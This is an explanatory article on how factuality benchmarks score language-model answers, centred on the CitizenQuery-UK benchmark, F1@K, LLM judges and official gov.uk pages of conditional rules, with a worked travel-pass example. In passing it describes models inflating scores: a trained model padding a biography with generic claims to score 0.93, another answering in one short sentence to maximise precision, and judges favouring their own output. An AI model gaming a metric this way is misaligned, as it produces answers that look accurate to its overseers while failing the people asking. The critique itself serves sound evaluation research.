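# Scoring model answers against an expected answer, a source page or the open web when the source is one official page of conditional rules

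## What can a factuality benchmark check an answer against?

A factuality benchmark tests how accurately a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions of fact. It consists of a fixed set of questions and a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers put the questions to several models and compare the models' average scores.

Scoring is the difficult part because a chatbot replies in free text. A correct reply can be worded in many ways, and a long reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Human graders can handle this, but they are expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of checking one short machine-written biography at $4. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model as a judge, which follows written instructions to compare the reply with some other text and return a verdict. In *RankJudge*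 (2026), a system for generating tests of judges, the judge is instructed to identify every factual claim in a reply and pass a claim only if a reference document directly supports it. A claim can paraphrase the document or be reasonably inferred from several of its sentences, but extrapolation and invented detail fail.

The benchmark's designers choose whether the judge compares the reply with an expected answer, a source page or the results of a web search.

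### Expected answer, source page, open web

An expected answer is one that the benchmark stores with the question and treats as correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of tests from Google, one of which examines what models remember from training. In that test, the stored answer to a question about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene is 206 °C, and any figure from 203 to 206 °C is accepted. The judge reads the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, then grades the reply as correct, incorrect, not attempted, or unknown if it cannot tell whether the two answers agree. Three people checked each stored answer, and the designers kept only questions with a single unambiguous answer that would not change over time.

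Page-based scoring gives the judge a document instead of a stored answer. In another FACTS test, the model answers a request about a long document, and the reply is checked against that document by two judges from different companies, because models tend to favour their own output. A reply fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the document. Other designs split the reply into claims, each a single checkable statement, and judge each claim separately. FActScore does this for biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Scoring claims separately helps because one sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information, as Min and colleagues found in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

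Web-based scoring checks an answer against search results instead of a given document. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) first uses a language model to extract the claims that can be checked against evidence, leaving out remarks such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. It then enters each claim into Google Search, and the judge decides whether the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results support the claim. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search the web on a user's behalf, uses much the same procedure but also counts pages cited in the reply as evidence.

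The source a model uses to find its answer can differ from what the judge checks that answer against. One of the FACTS tests gives every model a search engine, but it still scores against an expected answer because the judge compares the replies with stored answers.

### A page of conditional rules

Official guidance is difficult for all of these methods because one page has to serve everyone who might read it. Many of its rules are therefore conditional, meaning they apply only if some fact about the asker or the case holds. Gov.uk, the British government's website, has many pages like this, and *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from them. To answer one person, somebody has to apply the conditions by working out which of the page's rules hold for that person and what answer follows.

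An invented page about a travel pass is small enough to check by hand:

> The pass costs £40. If you are under 18 it is free, but a parent must sign the form. If you are not a British citizen, you must also send proof of address. Apply online. If you get a disability benefit, apply by post instead.

Someone asks: "I'm 17 and not a British citizen. How do I get the pass?"

The expected answer contains four facts. The pass is free instead of £40 and a parent signs the form, because the asker is 17. The asker sends proof of address, because they are not a British citizen, and applies online. The question doesn't mention disability benefits, and the expected answer assumes that the asker gets none.

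Suppose that three models reply as follows.

- Answer A: It is free. A parent must sign the form. Send proof of address. Apply online.
- Answer B: It costs £40. Send proof of address. Apply online.
- Answer C: The pass costs £40. If you are under 18 it is free, but a parent must sign the form. If you are not a British citizen, you must also send proof of address. Apply online, unless you get a disability benefit, in which case apply by post.

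Answer C contains all six of the page's rules, each with its condition. The methods will disagree about B and C.

### True, supported, and right for the asker

Calling a claim "correct" can mean that it is true, that a particular text supports it, or that it is right for the person asking. A benchmark can establish one of these without establishing the others.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for whether a text supports a sentence: put "According to this text" in front of the sentence and ask whether a reader would agree. Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*. "According to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes, although the paragraph never states his age. The test doesn't check whether the paragraph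 itself is accurate, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

A true claim can therefore fail for lack of evidence. Annotators working with Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported", which mostly covers inconclusive claims.

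Amatya, Setty and colleagues rechecked 300 claims by hand in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Where their two annotators agreed, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They also checked the same model-written biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, and the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for models that answered at length.

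*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distinction that the single label loses by marking each claim as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. It also ties each label to a date, since a claim can stop being true. The answers to 46% of its questions can change over time.

Whether a reply is true and whether the source supports it are more closely linked for an official page than for a biography, because the authority publishes its rules on that page. But a reply can still be true without being supported. If passes do arrive within three weeks, a reply that says so is true, but the travel pass page doesn't support it because it doesn't mention delivery.

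The field's terms do little to distinguish these things. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "factuality" only for correctness against real-world facts and "faithfulness" for agreement with a supplied text, but notes that researchers have no standard terms. Cheng and colleagues use "factuality" for both.

A claim can also be true and supported but useless to the person who asked. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. The reply scored 0.93 on the measure used to train the model, which divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims. Niwa and colleagues deal with this problem by labelling each claim's role. If the question is whether calling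 an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it is free is a main claim. A remark that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary, and one about the colour of fire engines is irrelevant. Only a quarter of the 1,913 claims in their benchmark were main claims.

Relevance is still too weak a requirement for conditional rules. "The pass costs £40" is relevant and appears word for word on the page, but a 17-year-old who believes it will expect to pay for something that is free for them. Quoting the page exactly doesn't prevent this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, built a system that matches quotations against stored records, and they point out that a match shows only that the quotation is faithful; the claim based on it may still not follow. Conversely, "The pass is free" is correct for the 17-year-old but, read alone, conflicts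 with the page's first sentence.

Stating the asker's facts in the claim removes both difficulties. "The pass is free for a 17-year-old" passes the "according to" test, and "A 17-year-old pays £40" fails it. Rashkin and colleagues interpret a sentence in the light of the conversation before it, so they read "he was 25 years old" as a statement about Harrison and his album. But their definition assumes two generic speakers who know nothing about each other beyond the text they exchange, so it covers an age the asker mentions but not one that a benchmark stores in a separate profile of the asker.

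### Precision, recall and F1@K

A benchmark that judges claims one at a time has to combine the verdicts into a score. Let a reply make T claims, of which the judge marks S as supported. Precision is the supported share:

P = S / T

Precision on its own favours models that say very little. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained answered requests for biographies with a single very short sentence, averaging 0.4 supported claims. Its precision of about 0.37 was the highest of the six models compared.

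Recall at K corrects for this by setting a target, K, for the number of supported claims. It rises until the reply reaches the target and then stops:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a reply needs both to be high to score well. A reply with no supported claims has an F1@K of 0. The model with the one-sentence biographies had an F1@K of about 0.04.

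If K = 4, a reply with one claim, which the judge marks as supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1@K of 0.4. A reply with ten claims, four of them supported, has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of about 0.57. A reply with four claims, all supported, has an F1@K of 1.

Recall here only counts the supported claims in a reply, regardless of which facts they cover. Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a mistake about the price of the pass lowers precision no more than a mistake about a side detail.

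The choice of K also affects the scores. Song and colleagues, who took F1@K from SAFE, an earlier web-based method, set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' replies on a subject. A model's score then depends partly on which other models are in the test. When Amatya and colleagues rescored one model's biographies with K values taken from different groups of models, its F1@K fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. With a stored expected answer, K can stay the same whichever models are tested. Majithia and colleagues set it to the number of claims in the expected answer to each question, which is 4 for the travel pass.

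## How does scoring against an expected answer work?

In the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark, the judge compares each reply with an expected answer that a language model wrote in advance. Every question comes from a gov.uk page, but the judge isn't given that page. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, published the benchmark with partners in February 2026.

### Writing the expected answers

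Majithia and colleagues scraped 2,781 gov.uk pages, gave the text to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, and instructed it to write four question-and-answer pairs at a time. For each pair, Qwen first invented a persona with an age band, gender, education, profession, level of digital skill, region, household income and role. It then wrote a question that this person might ask and a short answer "tailored to your chosen persona", using only the text of the page. This produced 22,066 pairs, about eight per page. People reviewed 100 of them.

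*Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (Simperl, 2026) shows one of these pairs. The persona is a parent aged 26 to 45, with secondary education and moderate income, who wants to know whether they can stop an ex-partner from getting a passport for their child. The expected answer says that this might be possible if the parent fears abduction or the child is vulnerable, and that the parent should contact HM Passport Office, which will usually act only if there is a court order. The row also stores the address of the source page and the date on which the answer was valid, 20 July 2025.

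Qwen applies the page's conditions because its instructions tell it to tailor the answer. In one example from those instructions, someone aged 15 and nine months asks whether they can start learning to drive a car at 16. The sample answer is that they can't drive on public roads until they are 17, even with supervision, unless they qualify under specific disability-related rules. This answer uses the age the asker gave and keeps the exception for disability, which the asker didn't mention.

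The tested models receive the question and most of the persona, but not the role, so they have the asker's age band and region even if the question mentions neither.

### From a reply to a score

The first step is to find replies that don't answer the question. A small classifier sorts replies into six types, using a scheme other researchers developed to test how models handle unsafe requests. Refusals and admissions of ignorance count as abstentions if the classifier's confidence is above 0.925. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer, because gov.uk uses disclaimers too.

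Abstentions receive no F1@K score, so a model that declines a difficult question doesn't lower its average. Majithia and colleagues report the abstention rate separately. A reply that only rejects a mistaken assumption in the question also counts as an abstention, although such a reply can be the most useful response to someone asking how to claim a benefit they can't get.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, then splits the remaining replies into claims. The expected answers went through the same process when the dataset was built, so each question has a fixed list of K facts. Human checkers found that the model usually produced two or three more claims per text than a person would. Majithia and colleagues expect this bias to cancel out because it affects both the replies and the expected answers. It may not cancel completely, since a long reply has more sentences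 to over-split than a short expected answer.

The same Llama model acts as the judge. It compares each claim with the whole list of expected facts and marks it as supported only if those facts back it up. The judge doesn't have to work out which rules apply to the asker, because the expected answer already accounts for that.

The last step is to calculate F1@K from the number of claims, the number supported and K. Majithia and colleagues also report verbosity, which is the number of claims in the reply minus K. Answer C about the travel pass makes six claims and K is 4, so its verbosity is +2.

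They need this second measure because F1@K doesn't penalise length itself. Once a reply has K supported claims, more claims lower the score only if the judge rejects them.

### The argument for leaving the page out

Majithia and colleagues start from the premise that only the text on a government website has the authority to answer a citizen's question. A web search is therefore unnecessary, and it could return false, outdated or malicious pages. This is a reason not to score replies against the web, but on its own it would favour checking them against the gov.uk page, much as FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia.

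Majithia and colleagues object to using the page because it contains rules for many different people. Before checking a reply, a judge would have to understand the conditions, use the question to work out which ones hold, and derive the facts that answer it for this particular asker. The researchers argue that this would take a sophisticated model and a lot of computation, and that every additional step could fail. With an expected answer, a much weaker model can do the judging.

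The argument also holds only if the expected answer is right. Majithia and colleagues assert that each one is "a perfect semantic representation" of the facts on the page that answer the question. They expect this because Qwen wrote the answers entirely from gov.uk text.

That reason does not justify the assumption. "The pass costs £40" comes entirely from the travel pass page and is wrong for a 17-year-old. To write a correct expected answer, Qwen had to interpret the conditions, determine which ones held for the persona and derive the relevant facts. Majithia and colleagues considered these steps too demanding and error-prone for a judge. The benchmark moves the work of applying the conditions from the judge to the generator but does not remove it.

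Working out each expected answer once, before scoring, has several advantages. Seven of the tested models answered 7,355 questions and the other four answered 500, all in two settings, which makes about 107,000 replies. Each expected answer was used about 14.5 times on average, so it was practical to produce the answers with a model nine times the size of the judge. Qwen also chose its own questions, so it could pick ones that the page answers clearly. And people can inspect a stored answer before anyone uses it to score a model.

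The disadvantage is that a mistake in an expected answer affects the scoring of every model. A model that applies the rule correctly loses marks, and one that makes the same mistake as Qwen gains them. Checking 100 pairs gives limited protection, because even if a random sample of that size contained no errors, up to 3% of the full dataset, or about 660 pairs, could still be wrong (at 95% confidence). At least one published answer looks wrong. It says that a payment from the tax authority typically takes three weeks, but up to ten days with bank details. In June 2026, the gov.uk page *Apply for financial help for an employee tax refund* gave 7 to 10 days for most payments and less with bank details. Correct answers can also go out of date when the page changes.

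The persona also lacks some facts that Qwen would need. It has no field for citizenship, although Majithia and colleagues' example of a conditional rule is about people who aren't British citizens. The age bands are also too broad for some rules. If a rule starts at 21, the 18 to 25 band doesn't show whether it applies. Unless the question supplies the missing fact, Qwen has to assume it or leave the condition in the answer.

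### What eleven models scored

Majithia and colleagues tested each model with no examples (zero-shot) and with three example question-answer pairs from earlier versions of the dataset (few-shot). The four ChatGPT models answered the smaller set of 500 questions. "Extra claims" is the average verbosity.

| Model | Zero-shot mean F1@K | Zero-shot median F1@K | Zero-shot extra claims | Few-shot mean F1@K | Few-shot extra claims |
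|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.63 | 0.863 | 15.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.68 | 0.840 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 8.39 | 0.797 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 6.62 | 0.860 | 7.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.40 | 0.803 | 4.77 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.17 | 0.820 | 12.48 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 14.01 | 0.780 | 15.11 |
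| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 11.78 | 0.754 | 10.24 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 7.50 | 0.800 | 7.66 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 8.45 | 0.797 | 8.50 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.69 | 0.799 | 7.54 |

Without examples, no model abstained on more than 1.4% of the questions. Most of the rates were close to what the classifier's mistakes alone would produce, since it wrongly labels about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention. Llama 3.1 8B came third in a test where it also split the replies into claims and judged those claims, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own output.

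The ranking depends on whether models are compared by median or mean score. ChatGPT o3 has the highest median but only a middling mean, because its scores vary so much. Their standard deviation is 0.33, although the middle half lies within a range of about 0.10. Scores of about 0.95 on six replies in seven and close to zero on the rest would produce similar figures. Majithia and colleagues describe such results as a "long tail" of unpredictable failures and consider them a serious barrier to trust.

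A score near zero is hard to interpret, however. A reply can get an important rule wrong and still have several supported claims. Very low scores could come from replies or expected answers that miss the subject entirely, or from failures in the scoring software. Somebody would have to read the replies to find out.

A reply can also score high despite a serious mistake. The Open Data Institute's announcement describes a reply in which Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. If this were the only unsupported claim among 20, and K were also 20, the reply would score 0.95. The error is about a condition, and it could lead her to apply for money she can't get.

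#### Did shorter answers become less accurate?

The examples barely changed the mean score across the eleven models, which went from 0.813 to 0.810, although Majithia and colleagues had expected them to help. Six models scored lower with the examples and five scored higher.

The effect of the examples is clearer when considered together with changes in length. Six models wrote shorter replies, and five of these scored lower. Among the seven models that answered the full set of questions, all five that wrote less scored lower and both that wrote more scored higher. The changes for the ChatGPT models are harder to interpret because none is larger than the margin of error on each mean, which is about 0.03 with 500 questions and standard deviations above 0.3.

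In its announcement, the Open Data Institute (ODI) concludes that accuracy fell when researchers forced models to be concise. But the researchers added three examples, which could have changed the style and content of the replies as well as their length. In its summary of the research, the ODI says only that shorter replies "sometimes" get more wrong.

F1@K also makes it difficult to tell whether accuracy fell. If K = 4, a reply with five claims, four of them supported, scores 0.89. If the model cuts the unsupported claim and one of the supported ones, the score falls to 0.86 because recall is lower, even though all three remaining claims are supported. Majithia and colleagues report F1@K without separate figures for precision and recall, so readers can't tell whether the shorter replies contained a larger share of unsupported claims or just fewer supported ones.

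An earlier version of the project found that examples helped a lot. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, in *OpenGovCorpus*, used about 7,500 pairs and several scoring methods, including a judge, text-similarity measures and a separate grader that took the persona into account. They found persona mismatches that the similarity measures alone had missed. The two projects differ in data and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. Similarity measures may give higher scores to replies that imitate the style of the examples, which F1@K doesn't do directly.

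### Recall that doesn't measure coverage

Recall usually means the share of relevant items that a system finds. *LongRecall* (2025) applies this definition to facts, dividing the number of reference facts a reply covers by the total number of reference facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures how well a reply covers a set of reference facts, and builds that set from documents retrieved for the question.

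CitizenQuery-UK has a list of expected facts for every question but uses only the list's length, K, so its recall doesn't depend on which of those facts the claims match.

Suppose a model tells the 17-year-old, "The pass is free. There is no charge. You pay nothing. It won't cost you any money." If the splitting step keeps these as four claims, the judge should mark all of them as supported, so precision, recall and F1@K are all 1. But the asker has learned only one of the four things they need to know, and nothing about how to apply. If recall measured coverage, it would be 0.25 and the combined score would be 0.40.

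Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop models from inflating their scores by repeating a correct fact, but the formula still gives full credit for each repetition that the judge counts as a separate claim.

The formula makes more sense in SAFE, where it originated. SAFE had no complete list of what a good reply should include, so it couldn't measure coverage and instead counted supported claims up to a target, K. *VeriFact* (2025) says factuality benchmarks generally lack a robust measure of recall, and it builds lists of reference facts to address this. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of reference claims, as CitizenQuery-UK does, for a task in which the model has to include exactly the claims it was given. This gives K a clear meaning, but a reply can still reach the target by repeating itself unless a separate check confirms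 that it covers the whole list.

### Too many supported claims

The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku suggest that this matters in practice. Recall can't exceed 1, so a score of F requires a precision of at least F / (2 − F). For Haiku's mean score:

P ≥ 0.8725 / (2 − 0.8725) ≈ 0.77

The judge therefore accepted at least 77% of the claims in an average Haiku reply. (The bound also holds for means because of the shape of the formula.) But these replies made, on average, 16.6 more claims than there were expected facts.

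If all the claims were distinct and each supported claim matched a different expected fact, a reply could have at most K supported claims, and its precision could be at most K / (K + 16.6). K would have to be about 57 for that limit to reach 0.77.

The expected answers average 499 characters, about 80 words, which is far too short for 57 facts. In Min and colleagues' data, biographies averaging 111 words contained about 26 claims. At the same density, an expected answer would contain about 20. Haiku's average reply would then have about 37 claims, and the judge would have accepted at least 28 of them with only about 20 facts to check them against.

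This is a rough inference from averages, and K differs from question to question. A few very long replies could also raise the average number of extra claims without lowering the average score much. The published spread of scores makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. At least three quarters of Haiku's replies scored above 0.82. If K were 20 throughout, none of those replies could have more than about eight extra claims, so the others would have to average more than 40.

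One explanation is that Haiku repeats itself. Majithia and colleagues read some of its replies and found tables and "repeated or loosely related information". If a table restates the paragraph above it, each repeated fact can count twice. A single expected fact can also support several narrower claims. For example, "A parent must sign the form" supports both "the form needs a signature" and "a parent has to be involved".

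The judge may also be too lenient. CitizenQuery-UK adapts its verification step from FActScore, in which the judge reads some text and a claim, then the question "True or False?". A judge can answer partly from memory, so it may accept a true claim that is absent from the text. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's errors as a judge mostly consisted of accepting unsupported claims. A smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, overestimated the share of supported claims by 14 to 17 percentage points for two of the three models being judged, even when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Llama-3.1-8B is newer, so its error rate may differ, but it is similar in size and does a similar job.

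Neither explanation fits easily with the human checks that Majithia and colleagues report. Annotators rarely found overlapping items in the lists of claims, and they differed only slightly from the judge over which claims were supported. But the checks covered only 100 outputs from all stages of the pipeline, so they may have included few of Haiku's longest replies. The paper also gives no agreement rate for the judge.

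We can't tell from the averages how much each explanation contributes. Both seem likely to contribute, since "repeated" information inflates the count even with a strict judge, while "loosely related" information should fail unless the judge is lenient. If the judge accepts true claims that aren't in the expected answer, the benchmark partly measures whether an 8-billion-parameter model thinks claims are true in general. Matching each accepted claim to a particular expected fact would expose both problems.

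### Scoring the travel pass

With a strict judge, the three replies to the 17-year-old score as follows against the four facts in the expected answer.

| Reply | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the four facts | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: £40, proof of address, apply online | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| C: all six rules, with conditions | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

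B loses precision for the wrong price and recall for having only two supported claims. The main strength of an expected answer is that the judge can reject the wrong price without knowing anything about age limits. "The pass costs £40" appears on the page, but in the expected answer the pass is free.

C's score assumes that the judge matches its conditional claims to the expected facts, for example "if you are under 18 it is free" to "the pass is free". That match is reasonable because the rule for under-18s makes the pass free for this asker. C then loses marks for giving the standard price and the instruction to apply by post, which are correct for other people but aren't supported by the expected answer. A lenient judge might accept those two claims as well, and then C would score 1.00 and the benchmark would no longer distinguish it from A.

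The penalty is reasonable if the asker has given all the relevant facts. They asked how to get the pass, and C leaves them to work out which rules apply, much as the page does. Somebody in a hurry could stop reading at "£40". Majithia and colleagues want models to keep to the amount of information gov.uk gives, but C gives exactly as much as the page and still loses marks, because the benchmark holds it to the length of the expected answer instead.

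The penalty is harder to defend when a relevant fact is missing. The expected answer assumes that the 17-year-old gets no disability benefit. If they do get one, A sends them to the wrong application process and still scores 1.00, while C loses marks for telling them to apply by post.

The expected answer to the passport question has a similar gap, with more serious consequences. The gov.uk page *Stop someone getting a passport*, as it stood in August 2026, warns parents not to stop a child's passport if the child has already been taken overseas, because this makes it harder to get the child back and may be illegal. The parent in the dataset doesn't say where the child is, and the expected answer leaves the warning out. A strict judge should therefore mark down an answer that includes the warning, because the expected answer doesn't support it.

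The ODI criticises Qwen3 32B for telling a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking what legal form the charity took, which determines both the return it has to file and the deadline. But F1@K gives no credit for asking. A reply that only asked about the legal form would contain no supported claims, so it would score 0 unless the classifier removed it as an abstention. A model that guessed the same legal form as the expected answer could score 1.00.

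## Can a judge apply a page's conditional rules, and at what cost?

Majithia and colleagues chose not to score answers against a source page because they expected judges to struggle with the page's conditions. Earlier benchmarks that score against a document provide little evidence on whether judges would struggle, because their designers chose sources and questions that require applying few conditions.

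### From FActScore to FACTS Grounding

Min and colleagues defined a model's FActScore as the average share of claims in its replies that a chosen source supports, leaving out replies in which the model declines to answer. When human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automatic version came within 2% of the human scores, but its individual verdicts can be less reliable than this suggests, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the average.

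The definition makes three assumptions:

- Nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim matters equally.
- The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built with open models, restates all three. A page of conditional rules breaks the last one, because "the pass costs £40" and "it is free" conflict until the reader knows the asker's age. The first is also doubtful, since whether the travel pass page supports "apply online" depends on a benefit the asker never mentioned.

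Min and colleagues note that Perplexity should have scored 100% if it had copied the right Wikipedia article. For a biography, that would be a decent answer. Copying a page of conditional rules also gives perfect precision, and answer C more or less does this.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies page-based scoring to longer documents. People wrote 1,719 requests, each about a document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and run up to 32,000. Each of three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) passes a reply only if the document supports all of it, and the score is the average of their pass rates.

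On average, models rated their own replies 3.23% higher than those of other models. The judges also differed in strictness. On the public half of the requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 70.8% of the replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o accepted 50.2% of them.

A reply can pass this test by saying almost nothing. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could answer that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports. The same three models therefore also judge whether each reply addresses the request, and a reply fails if all three agree that it doesn't. This filter lowered the scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranking of the top two models. The judges weren't very good at this task individually. Each was right on 67% to 70% of 450 test replies, and the published error rates imply that always giving the more common verdict would have been right on 67%.

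For version 2, in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised their instructions. They chose these judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 replies. The published precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 of the replies and rejected 68, which gives the counts in the last two columns below.

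| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Bad replies caught (of 68) | Good replies rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | new | 65.3 | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | new | 65.2 | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | old | 64.9 | 80.0% | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | old | 61.8 | 79.1% | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | old | 59.7 | 75.9% | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 56.9 | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
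| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 53.2 | 67.8% | 19 | 54 |

Macro-F1 averages a judge's F1 scores on good and bad replies, so the rarer bad replies count as much as the good ones. Accuracy is misleading here because a judge that accepted everything would be right 79% of the time, more often than either of the chosen judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the bad replies. GPT-5 missed a third of them and rejected more than a quarter of the good ones.

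These judges had the right document, and the people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that needed mathematical or logical reasoning. The table therefore mostly shows how well a judge compares a reply with a text when it has little need to work out which parts of the text apply. Judging single claims should be easier than judging a whole reply, where overlooking one claim can make the verdict wrong.

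### Scoring the travel pass against the page

In version 1, the instructions that worked best for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o told the judge to quote an excerpt that fully supports each sentence of the reply. A judge could follow these instructions exactly and still accept answer B's claim that the pass costs £40, because that sentence is on the page.

The table compares a judge that only matches sentences with one that applies the conditions.

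| Reply | Claims | Accepted by matching sentences | Accepted by applying the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the four facts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: £40, proof of address, apply online | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C: all six rules, with conditions | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Matching sentences gives all three replies a precision of 1.00. Applying the conditions lowers B to 0.67 but leaves A and C tied. Everything in C is correct if the judge reads "The pass costs £40" together with the exception that follows it. C scored lower than A when compared with the expected answer.

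Stricter matching makes the problem worse. If the judge accepts a claim only when the page states it without a condition, it rejects three of A's four claims, because the free pass, the parent's signature and the proof of address all depend on who is asking. A's precision falls to 0.25. The judge still accepts B's £40 price and "apply online", so B's precision is 0.67, higher than A's even though B gives the wrong price and A gets everything right.

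Precision also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. "Apply online" on its own has a precision of 1.00 with any of these judges, although it omits the price, the signature and the proof of address. The FACTS filter might catch such a thin reply. It would be less likely to catch B for leaving out the parent's signature, because B does address the question.

To measure omissions, the judge needs a list of what this asker should be told, which it can only get by applying the conditions. If it uses the four facts for the 17-year-old, B's F1@K is 0.57, the same as against the expected answer.

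### What applying the conditions involves

A judge that works from the page has five things to do, and it can go wrong at each of them.

| Task | How it could fail on the travel pass page |
|---|---|
| Find the relevant rules | The judge overlooks the rule about parents and accepts a reply that says a 17-year-old can sign the form alone. |
| Read the asker's circumstances | A mother asks on behalf of her 17-year-old son, and the judge uses the mother's age. |
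| Handle exceptions and missing facts | The judge assumes that the asker gets no disability benefit and rejects a reply that explains what to do if they get one. |
| Derive the answer for this person | The judge treats the rules on age and citizenship as alternatives and drops the proof of address. |
| Compare the reply with that answer | The judge works out that the pass is free, then accepts "It costs £40" because the sentence is on the page. |

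Most of these failures occur in tests where models answer questions rather than judge answers. For *RuleArena*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) collected 95 real rules about American Airlines baggage fees, US income tax and player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA), and wrote 816 test cases based on them. The model receives the rules and a case, and must work out what the passenger pays, what tax is due or whether the transaction is allowed.

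The rules that models overlooked most often were mostly conditional ones, such as the fee for an oversized bag. One bag measured 64 inches and weighed 98 pounds, which meant a $30 fee for size and a $200 fee for weight. The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added the two. In the basketball cases, models also confused similar rules that apply to different teams. Adding irrelevant rules to the prompt lowered scores too. That is a concern for official guidance, because a page written for everyone contains many rules that are irrelevant to the person asking.

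Models also misread the facts of a case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,232 cases about US taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. In some tests, the model translated the rules and the case into a computer program, which let the researchers see where it had gone wrong. In the hard tax calculations that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, between 42% and 52% of the errors came from applying the correct rule to a wrong fact, such as the wrong filing status. In the hard housing law cases they failed on every attempt, more than 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule.

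Missing facts are harder to handle because the right response depends on exactly what the asker has said. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) discusses two questions about the guidance page *Raise a grievance at work*. A worker can bring a colleague or a trade union representative to the meeting, and can bring a relative if the employer's HR procedure allows it. If she asks who can come, the answer has to include the HR condition, but if she asks who else can come "if our HR policy allows them to", the answer should leave it out because her question already assumes it is met.

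*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that checks loan applications against a lender's written policies, which is closer to a judge's task. The prototype found most of the known departures from policy, but some rules depended on information in other systems. It also tended to interpret the policy conservatively and sometimes reported problems that weren't there. Its developers could tolerate these false reports because a person follows up each finding. A benchmark judge that made the same errors would mark down correct answers, usually with nobody checking.

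A judge with the right rules and facts can still combine them incorrectly. In one RuleArena tax case, a model correctly set out to multiply $146,144 by 0.24, but gave the result as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. Few questions about gov.uk pages need arithmetic like this, but small error rates compound wherever an answer depends on several rules. If a judge applies each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will apply ten rules without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

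### How well do current models apply written rules?

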